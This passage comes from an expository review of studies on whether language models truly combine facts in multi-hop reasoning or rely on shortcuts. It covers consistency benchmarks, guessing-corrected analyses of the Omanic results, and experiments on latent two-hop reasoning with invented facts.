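The models were nearly perfect on new problems from the same generator. Ariyani and colleagues also tested them on problems from two other generators, Rule Priority and Label Priority, which produce a narrower range of premises. All the fine-tuned models got every zero-step problem right. But on three-step Label Priority problems, Llama 3.2 3B scored only 68.8% and Qwen2.5 7B 73.3%.

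These problems required no new kind of reasoning, so Ariyani and colleagues looked for differences in presentation. They found that some Label Priority problems repeated premises and both generators put the simple statements at the end of the list. They then varied these features. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the best models, across all depths.

| Change to the test problems | Same generator as training | Rule Priority | Label Priority |
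|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Ten repeated premises added | 98.0 | 93.2 | 94.9 |
| Simple statements moved to the start | 97.7 | 89.5 | 89.4 |

Repeating or reordering premises can't change what follows from them. Ariyani and colleagues infer that the models rely on shortcuts even for very simple problems. The drops in accuracy show that the model is sensitive to irrelevant changes, but it still answered about nine in ten problems correctly, so it can't have relied on premise order alone.

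Accuracy fell more when the premises were reworded as "if" sentences with the same meaning, such as "If Alice is not noisy then Alice is cheerful". On three-step problems, it fell from 97.6% to 76.0% on the original generator and from 98.0% to 60.8% on Label Priority, but on zero-step problems it stayed at 99.6% or higher. So the model could still look up facts but often failed to combine them in the new wording. Replacing "Alice" with other names made almost no difference.

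Changing the training data partly fixed these failures. When the training problems included repeated premises, the model handled repetition better, though it still lost accuracy on Label Priority. Training on several orders reduced the effect of order but lowered accuracy on three-step Label Priority problems. As with Jiang and Bansal's fake paragraphs, training a model to avoid one shortcut didn't make it reliable in general.

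OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons step by step and had no extra training on these problems, scored at least 99.2% at every depth on all three sets when the prompt asked for its reasoning. Most of its few mistakes came from taking words too literally for the puzzle, such as treating "podgy" and "overweight" as the same property. Ariyani and colleagues didn't report its results with added repetitions or a changed order. *Structural reasoning — or surface-level sensitivity?* (Es-Sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) applies the same standard to newer reasoning models. If the reasoning is real, accuracy should stay stable when a problem changes in form but not in meaning.

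### From artificial problems to real questions

Training on artificial problems can also improve a model's answers to natural multi-hop questions. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on program-generated problems about invented people and situations. One dataset, PhantomWiki, has questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" Another, GSM-∞, has arithmetic word problems that take 2 to 20 operations. Neither contains facts that would help with questions about the real world.

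The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for each correct final answer. After Qwen3-0.6B was trained on PhantomWiki, its F1 rose by between 56% and 131% of its original value on five multi-hop benchmarks, including HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

For comparison, Kabra and colleagues also used GSM-∞ for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked solutions. This is closer to how the older models in the experiments above learned, although they saw only the answers.

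| Model | Training on GSM-∞ | GSM-∞ accuracy | HotpotQA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 2.4 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Worked solutions | 77.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Reinforcement learning | 64.5 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 13.5 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Worked solutions | 77.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Reinforcement learning | 85.3 | 66.6 |

Training on worked solutions made both models far better at the artificial problems but made little difference on HotpotQA. Reinforcement learning gave the smaller model a lower score on the artificial problems and a higher one on HotpotQA. A model's success on its training task can therefore be a poor guide to its performance on other tasks.

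Some of the improvement could come from learning the required answer format. To check, Kabra and colleagues rewarded models only for using the right format. This raised the HotpotQA F1 of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 2 to 43, so most of that model's apparent progress could be unrelated to reasoning. They argue that the Qwen3 models already knew the format and must have learned to combine facts. That seems right for Qwen3-0.6B, which gained only about 2 points from the format reward. But the argument is much weaker for Qwen3-1.7B, which gained about 5 points from the format reward, compared with 7 from reinforcement learning on GSM-∞.

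The models' written reasoning is better evidence. MuSiQue includes the correct answers to its sub-questions, and more of these intermediate answers appeared in the models' reasoning as training went on, even though training rewarded only final answers. A model could mention a correct intermediate answer without using it, but we would expect this increase if training had taught the models to work through the steps.

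These results only partly test whether training on more steps carries over to fewer. PhantomWiki's training questions range from one hop to nine, so the models practised on short questions as well as long ones. GSM-∞ has no one-step problems, but all five benchmarks consist of multi-hop questions, so they don't measure whether the models improved on single-hop ones. The benefits were less consistent for models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. Those models were better to begin with, and limited computer memory forced Kabra and colleagues to train them with less suitable settings.

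In another recent experiment, multi-hop training hardly transferred. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection*, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 80,000 generated questions that link clauses in legal contracts. The model's F1 on questions about other contracts rose from 21.66 to 38.58, but its HotpotQA score rose by only about 0.56%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly learned the style of the legal answers.

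This is unsurprising, because the model was trained to answer without seeing the contracts and so got no practice at finding and connecting facts in a text. It did learn to end its answers with codes that looked like citations to particular clauses, and 89% of its answers followed the required citation format. When Chen and colleagues supplied relevant contract text along with the question, only 8% did.

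## Do general-purpose language models show the same inconsistency?

The systems had all trained on HotpotQA, and for about half the HotpotQA questions they answered correctly, they got at least one sub-question wrong. General-purpose language models such as GPT-4 usually answer from a prompt without that training, though false chains of evidence can still mislead them. If they also answer hard questions correctly while failing the easier sub-questions, fine-tuning on flawed data can't be the whole explanation.

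### Right on the harder question, wrong on the easier one

*Hierarchical Deconstruction of LLM Reasoning* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2024) started with 91 difficult questions that people wrote about college science and mathematics textbooks. GPT-4 Turbo broke each one into questions about procedures, then broke those into questions about facts and concepts. For example, explaining why a neural network trains faster with one activation function than with another requires knowing what an activation function is. The resulting dataset, DepthQA, has 1,571 questions. GPT-4 Turbo also graded the models' answers from 1 to 5.

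Ko and colleagues call it a backward discrepancy when a model does worse on an easier question than on the harder ones that build on it. If $f(q)$ is the model's grade on the easier question and $\bar f_{\text{harder}}$ is its average grade on the harder ones, then

$$\text{backward discrepancy}(q) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\bar f_{\text{harder}} - f(q)}{4}\right)$$

The 4 is the largest possible gap between two grades. A model that gets 5 on the harder questions and 3 on the easier one has a discrepancy of 0.5. Ko and colleagues averaged this over the cases where the harder questions had a mean grade above 4.

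The average gap was 0.134 (about half a grade) for LLaMA 2 7B, the weakest model tested, and 0.044 (about a fifth of a grade) for LLaMA 3 70B, the strongest. But the gaps were uneven from case to case. LLaMA 3 8B averaged 0.075 because it did worse on the easier question in 23% of cases, by about 1.3 grades each time.

Some of this measured inconsistency would appear even in a perfectly consistent model. The formula counts gaps in one direction and sets gaps in the other to zero, so random variation in the answers or the grading can only raise the average.

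Ko and colleagues read through examples to find out what went wrong. LLaMA 2 7B and LLaMA 3 70B could both explain why continued fractions are important for describing tangles, a topic in knot theory, but neither could describe how to construct the tangle for a given number. Ko and colleagues suggest that models can memorise a conceptual explanation more easily than a procedure whose numbers change from one problem to the next. They found some support for this using a statistical test for text that a model has probably seen in training. In the larger models, backward discrepancies were relatively more common where the answers looked memorised.

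The explanation is plausible, but the example makes me doubt that the "easier" question is easier. Many students would rather write a paragraph about why tangles matter than construct a tangle. DepthQA takes its levels from an educational framework that places procedures below analysis, and that ordering doesn't necessarily match difficulty.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, avoided most of this doubt by building each hard problem from an easy one. For example, the easy problem might be to count John's bedrooms, given that he has 2 houses with 3 bedrooms each. The hard version is to count the bedroom windows, given also that each bedroom has 2. Solving the hard problem properly requires doing everything the easy one does. Their benchmark, ConsisEval, has 732 such pairs in mathematics, programming and instruction following.

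The consistency score is the probability that a model solves the easy problem, given that it has solved the hard one. If $P(a_i)$ and $P(b_i)$ are the model's chances of solving the easy and hard problems of pair $i$ in a single attempt, then

$$\text{consistency score} = \frac{\sum_i P(a_i)\,P(b_i)}{\sum_i P(b_i)}$$

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average score, 92.2%, which means it failed the easy problem in about 8% of the cases where it solved the hard one. Llama 2 7B scored 65.5%.

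That is far below the failure rates on HotpotQA, though each pair has only one easy problem instead of two. It is also close to what ordinary mistakes would produce. GPT-4 Turbo solved 96.2% of all the easy mathematics problems, and its consistency score in mathematics was 96.8%. It was hardly more likely to solve an easy problem after solving the hard version, but there was little room for improvement. Weaker models had more room. Llama 2 7B, for example, solved 34.3% of the easy mathematics problems and had a consistency score of 57.9%.

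Yang, Zhang and colleagues examined GPT-4's inconsistent answers in mathematics and found five kinds of mistake: using redundant information, taking a number from the wrong day, misreading what the question asked for, counting from day 1 instead of day 0, and making arithmetic errors. These look like lapses that happened on the easy problem but not on the hard one, and none of them is a way to reach an answer despite a missing step. The researchers say the deeper reasons remain unclear.

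They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 2,500 school mathematics problems, varying the share that needed many steps. Consistency generally rose with that share and was highest at 80%. So training mainly on longer problems didn't do the harm on shorter ones that it did with RuleTakers.

### Four steps and a final answer

Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, applied the idea of sub-questions to newer models. Their benchmark has 967 four-hop questions, each with four answer options. One asks which political party, in the country of citizenship of the author of *Candida*, was founded as many years before 1968 as there are ways to choose a 3-member committee from 7 people. It has these steps:

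1. Who is the author of *Candida*? (Bernard Shaw)
2. What is Bernard Shaw's country of citizenship? (Ireland)
3. How many 3-member committees can be formed from 7 people? (35)
4. Which Irish party was founded 35 years before 1968? (Fine Gael)

Gu and colleagues tested each step as a separate four-option question, with the correct answers to the earlier steps filled in. The last step has the same answer and options as the whole question, so it resembles the second sub-question in HotpotQA.

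With a chain of thought, GPT-5.4 scored 93.80%, 95.66%, 92.66% and 79.63% on the four steps. Suppose that it needs all four to answer the whole question, and that an error on one step is independent of errors on the others. It should then answer

$$0.9380 \times 0.9566 \times 0.9266 \times 0.7963 \approx 66.2\%$$

of the whole questions correctly. It actually got 70.84%, which might suggest that it reached some answers by a shortcut.

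Guessing is enough to explain the difference. If GPT-5.4 picked one of the four options at random whenever a step failed, it would get a quarter of the remaining 33.8% right and score 74.7%.

That estimate is a little too generous, because the step scores already include lucky guesses. In the whole question, the model sees options only for the last step, so it can't use the options to guess that the author is Shaw. The same adjustment for guessing as for the options-only scores turns a step score $s$ into an estimate $k$ of the share of answers that the model really knows:

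$$k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

For GPT-5.4, this gives 91.7%, 94.2%, 90.2% and 72.8% for the four steps. The product is 56.8%, and guessing on the other questions raises it to 67.6%. The next table gives the same calculations, in percentages, for the three models whose step scores Gu and colleagues highlight.

| Model | Chain of thought | Product of step scores | Product plus guessing | Corrected for lucky steps | Actual score |
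|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 66.2 | 74.7 | 67.6 | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 67.1 | 75.4 | 68.4 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Yes | 65.4 | 74.0 | 66.8 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 41.7 | 56.3 | 46.9 | 49.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 47.9 | 60.9 | 51.7 | 55.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | No | 44.5 | 58.3 | 48.9 | 44.9 |

In five of the six rows, the actual score lies between the two estimates that allow for guessing. For the models that used a chain of thought, the actual score is 3 to 6 points higher than the corrected estimate. A shortcut could produce this gap, but so could ruling out one or two options before guessing.

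The independence assumption matters even more. A model that knows little about Irish history may fail several steps of the same question, which would leave more questions with all four steps right than the product of the step averages indicates. GPT-5.4 would have got every step right on 61.75% of the questions if its errors never overlapped, and on 79.63% if they overlapped as much as possible. The higher figure exceeds the share of whole questions it answered correctly, so the step averages are compatible with a sub-question failure rate of zero.

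Gu and colleagues grouped the whole questions by how many of their steps a model had answered wrongly. When all four steps were right, accuracy without a chain of thought was only about 60%, averaged across models, and a chain of thought added 21.9 points. The benefit shrank as the number of wrong steps grew, and with three wrong steps a chain of thought lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Gu and colleagues call this a "knowledge floor", meaning that writing out the steps helps a model combine facts it has but doesn't supply the ones it lacks.

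The 60% shows the reverse of the failure that Tang and colleagues measured, since these models could answer the parts but often not the whole question. Lucky guesses make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. By the calculation above, when GPT-5.4 without a chain of thought chose all four answers correctly, it would have known them all, without guessing, only about 70% of the time. Even if it always combined the facts it knew, it would score only about 77% on those questions. The remaining gap still suggests that these models have trouble combining facts when they don't write out the steps.

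The last step was the hardest for all three models in the table. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of combining several facts. But the last step in the *Candida* question requires both a subtraction and the founding date of a party, so it may just be a harder question. Without a chain of thought, the error rate on the last step rose by 4.7 points to 33.0% when models had to use their own earlier answers instead of the correct ones. Most errors on that step therefore didn't come from earlier mistakes.

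For the scores without a chain of thought, Gu and colleagues asked for only the answer. GPT-5.4 wrote 13 tokens on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 611. Claude evidently often wrote out some reasoning anyway, so its lower scores don't reliably measure how well it does without written steps. Asking for a chain of thought didn't always help either. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the whole questions fell from 62.77% to 54.60% with one.

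With a chain of thought, GPT-5.4 scored 70.84% when it had answer options, but its exact-match score was only 27.09% when it had to write its own answer. Strict matching accounts for some of that drop, since its F1 was 43.58, but the multiple-choice scores probably overstate how often the models could find the answer themselves. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest multiple-choice score with a chain of thought, 76.95%. The paper's introduction gives 73.11% as the best result, but its full tables include several higher ones.

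Gu and colleagues also generated about 10,300 training questions. Fine-tuning on these raised Qwen3-8B's score without a chain of thought from 25.65%, about chance, to 53.62%. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 56.44% when it wrote out its reasoning, so it must already have contained many of the facts. This fits Gu and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning mostly trained it to organise them.

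### Which steps do models write down?

A chain of thought lets researchers look for missing steps directly. Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, had people examine the written reasoning of six models on questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The annotators counted a hop each time the reasoning drew evidence from a new document, compared the number of hops with the number the question was meant to require, and assigned one of seven categories:

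| Number of hops | Category |
|---|---|
| As many as required | All correct |
| As many as required | Some wrong |
| Too few | Those present are correct |
| Too few | Some wrong |
| Too many | Irrelevant hops come after the required ones |
| Too many | Irrelevant hops come before or among the required ones |
| Any | The model misunderstood the question |

When a model's written reasoning leaves out a hop but its answer is right, this is similar to the shortcuts in HotpotQA. An earlier version of the annotation scheme put such cases in a separate category, "short-cut". The final version groups them with wrong answers that have the same gap, and the annotators recorded separately whether each answer was right.

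Models more often wrote too many hops than too few, especially on harder questions. On MuSiQue, between 37% and 62% of each model's responses contained what Yadav and colleagues call overthinking, such as checking the same fact repeatedly or including irrelevant details. Fully correct reasoning became rarer as questions required more hops. For the smallest Llama-based model, it fell from 53% on two-hop questions to 16% on three-hop and 9% on four-hop questions.

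Yadav and colleagues report that correct answers came almost exclusively from fully correct reasoning. But in their own results, DeepSeek-R1 answered MuSiQue questions very accurately even though its reasoning was fully correct much less often. It may not have taken shortcuts, since reasoning that finds every required fact and then continues into irrelevant steps also doesn't count as fully correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behavior was closer to the inconsistency seen in fine-tuned models. On some comparison questions it skipped an intermediate hop and still gave the right answer, which Yadav and colleagues interpret as possible shortcut use.

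A step missing from a model's written reasoning can have different explanations, though. Many HotpotQA questions can be answered from one paragraph, so a model that uses only that paragraph may give a complete argument with one hop fewer than the question was meant to require. A model may also have found the bridge entity without writing it down.

Counting hops is also difficult to automate. Yadav and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini repeat the annotators' work, and its agreement with them on MuSiQue ranged from 47% to 78%, depending on which model had written the reasoning.

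### Knowing the parts but not the whole

Omanic found that models could answer all four steps and still miss the whole question. Ofir Press and colleagues named this kind of failure the compositionality gap in a 2023 paper. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) cites that paper as showing that models often fail two-hop questions when they can't write out the steps, even if they can answer each part. For example, a model may know that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his wife was Yoko Ono, but fail to name the spouse of the song's performer when it has to answer immediately.

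Real facts make it hard to tell what a correct answer means. Many web pages mention "Imagine" and Yoko Ono together, so a model could connect them without ever thinking of Lennon. Balesni and colleagues therefore invented 693 sets of linked facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, as follows:

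1. For 450 of the sets, the training data contained both facts and the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both with and without written steps. This gave the models a chance to learn how to combine facts.
2. For the other 243 sets, it contained only the two separate facts.
3. The test consisted of the two-hop questions about those 243 sets.

The models learned the separate facts almost perfectly, and mostly answered the two-hop questions correctly when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. For the two open models, Balesni and colleagues also measured the probability the model gave to the right answer, which was about the same as for a random city from the test.

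This result is striking because the test allowed no shortcut. The models could supply the facts and interpret the question, and they had been given hundreds of examples of the task, which rules out several simpler explanations for the failure.

Balesni and colleagues then tested whether the facts were stored in the wrong order. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer can use only the output of earlier ones. To answer in one go, the model has to retrieve Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. If the facts were stored in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in a usable order, so bad ordering alone should leave accuracy near 50%. Even when they trained Llama 3 8B with the facts about spouses confined to its early layers and the facts about birthplaces to later ones, the model still failed.

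Where the facts appeared in the training data made more difference. *The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, reports that Llama 3 8B could answer some of the two-hop questions without written steps if each pair of facts had appeared in the same training document. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model trained on text in which "Russ" is followed by "Showing" can associate the two directly.

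The model could also answer some of the questions without fine-tuning if the facts were in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues mixed the two relevant facts with those from ten other sets, in random order, so knowing that the answer was a city wasn't enough. This setup is closer to HotpotQA, where the passages come with the question. The complete failure with separately learned facts therefore doesn't apply to reading comprehension, where the model can look at both facts at once.

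*The Two-Hop Curse* concluded that language models have no general ability to combine facts without writing out the steps. Balesni and colleagues withdrew that conclusion after another experiment, in which they invented only one of the two facts. They taught a model that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, then asked who created Kevin's favourite programming language. The model often answered correctly. It had learned about Python's creator in pre-training and about Kevin in fine-tuning, and no document could have linked Kevin to the answer.

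So the models can combine two separately learned facts, but in these experiments they couldn't when both were learned in fine-tuning. Balesni and colleagues now warn that an artificial experiment can cause a model to fail, just as a flawed benchmark can let it succeed. Their invented facts appeared in 30 rewordings of a few templates, while a fact like the origin of Python appears in thousands of different contexts in a model's training data. This variety may make such facts easier for models to combine with others, though the experiments don't establish that.

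Results on real facts were also uneven. *The Two-Hop Curse* tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, only on questions whose parts they could answer. All nine did much better when they wrote out their reasoning steps. Without written steps, they got every question wrong in more than half of the categories, which suggests that success depended on the kind of fact involved.

### When the two facts have never appeared together

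Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to remove shortcuts from questions about real facts. One of their example questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model could get this right because Johansson's name often appears near "United States", or because the United States is a common answer to questions about countries. Yang, Kassner and colleagues judged that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset could be answered through such shortcuts.

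They searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose starting point and answer never appeared together in any of them. They also dropped questions that a model could answer without the name of the person or place it started from. Some shortcuts may remain, because the documents are a substitute for the models' real training data, which is mostly secret. A check using Google Search gave similar results for the types of question that models did well on.

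The test covered 41 models and counted only two-hop questions for which a model knew both facts. The share that a model answered correctly without writing the bridge entity depended heavily on what that entity was. The best models answered about 80% correctly when it was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of the country where a university is located, but only about 5% when it was a year. Larger models did slightly better, but writing out the steps helped far more and worked for every kind of bridge entity.

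The 80% comes from the 166 questions whose bridge entity is a country. Most of the dataset's 7,232 questions (6,975) have a year instead. Filtering removed most of the questions about countries, because places and facts about them often appear together. The figure is therefore good evidence that models can combine some facts without shortcuts, but little evidence of how often they do so.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues also examined the vectors that models compute at each layer to represent the text so far. They tested whether these vectors contained information about the bridge entity, and found a clear representation of it more often for the kinds of question that models answered well. We would expect this if the models found the bridge entity and then used it to reach the answer.

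But this is only a correlation. A model might represent Lennon because "Imagine" is associated with him, yet get "Yoko Ono" directly from the song's title. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) still treats it as unclear whether models break a multi-hop question into single steps internally or store the combined relation, such as "the spouse of the performer of", as a separate fact.

In another experiment with invented facts, Balesni and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B an additional training objective that rewarded it for representing the bridge entity in one of its middle layers, just after the question described that entity. The model still couldn't answer the two-hop questions without writing out the steps. Encouraging a model to represent the bridge entity is evidently not enough to make it use that representation. A more direct test of whether a model uses the representation would be to change it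 while the model is answering, say from Lennon to another singer, and check whether the answer changes to that singer's spouse.
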